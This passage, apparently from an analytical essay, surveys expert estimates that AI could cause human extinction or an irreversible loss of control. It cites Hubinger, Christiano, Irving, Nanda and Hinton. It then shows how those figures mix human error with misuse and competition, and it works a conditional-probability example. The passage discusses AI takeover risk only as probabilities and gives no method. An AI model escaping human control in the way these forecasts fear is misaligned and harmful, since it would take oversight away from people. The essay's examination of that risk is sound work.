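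The resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon in September 2026 prompted a new round of estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 per cent or more. Their estimates come from a series of interviews whose makers admit that the interviewees are not a representative sample.

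Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called a 10 per cent chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said nobody knows how to estimate it. People who build AI know useful things about how the systems behave, but they have never observed the event they are forecasting. When several of them say 10 per cent, they may have reached the number independently or heard it from one another.

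Hardly any of these estimates isolates human error. Most also count catastrophes caused by terrorists who use AI to make a virus, governments that use it in a war, and companies that know a system is unsafe but release it to stay ahead of a rival. The 2023 question about control comes closer, but it would still count cases where a company knowingly accepted the danger. Carlsmith leaves out misuse by people, but his third and fourth premises allow for haste and competition as well as mistakes.

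Most of the estimates also cover a period of time, whereas the error claim assumes that someone builds a superintelligence. Suppose a researcher gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2050 and a 50 per cent chance that a superintelligence exists by then. If she thinks extinction from AI would require a superintelligence, her estimate of the risk given that one is built is 20 per cent. If she attributes half of that risk to mistakes the builders fail to catch, the risk from human error is 10 per cent. Another researcher who also gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2050 might think a superintelligence is almost certain by then and attribute nine-tenths of the risk to misuse, which would leave a risk from error of about 1 per cent.
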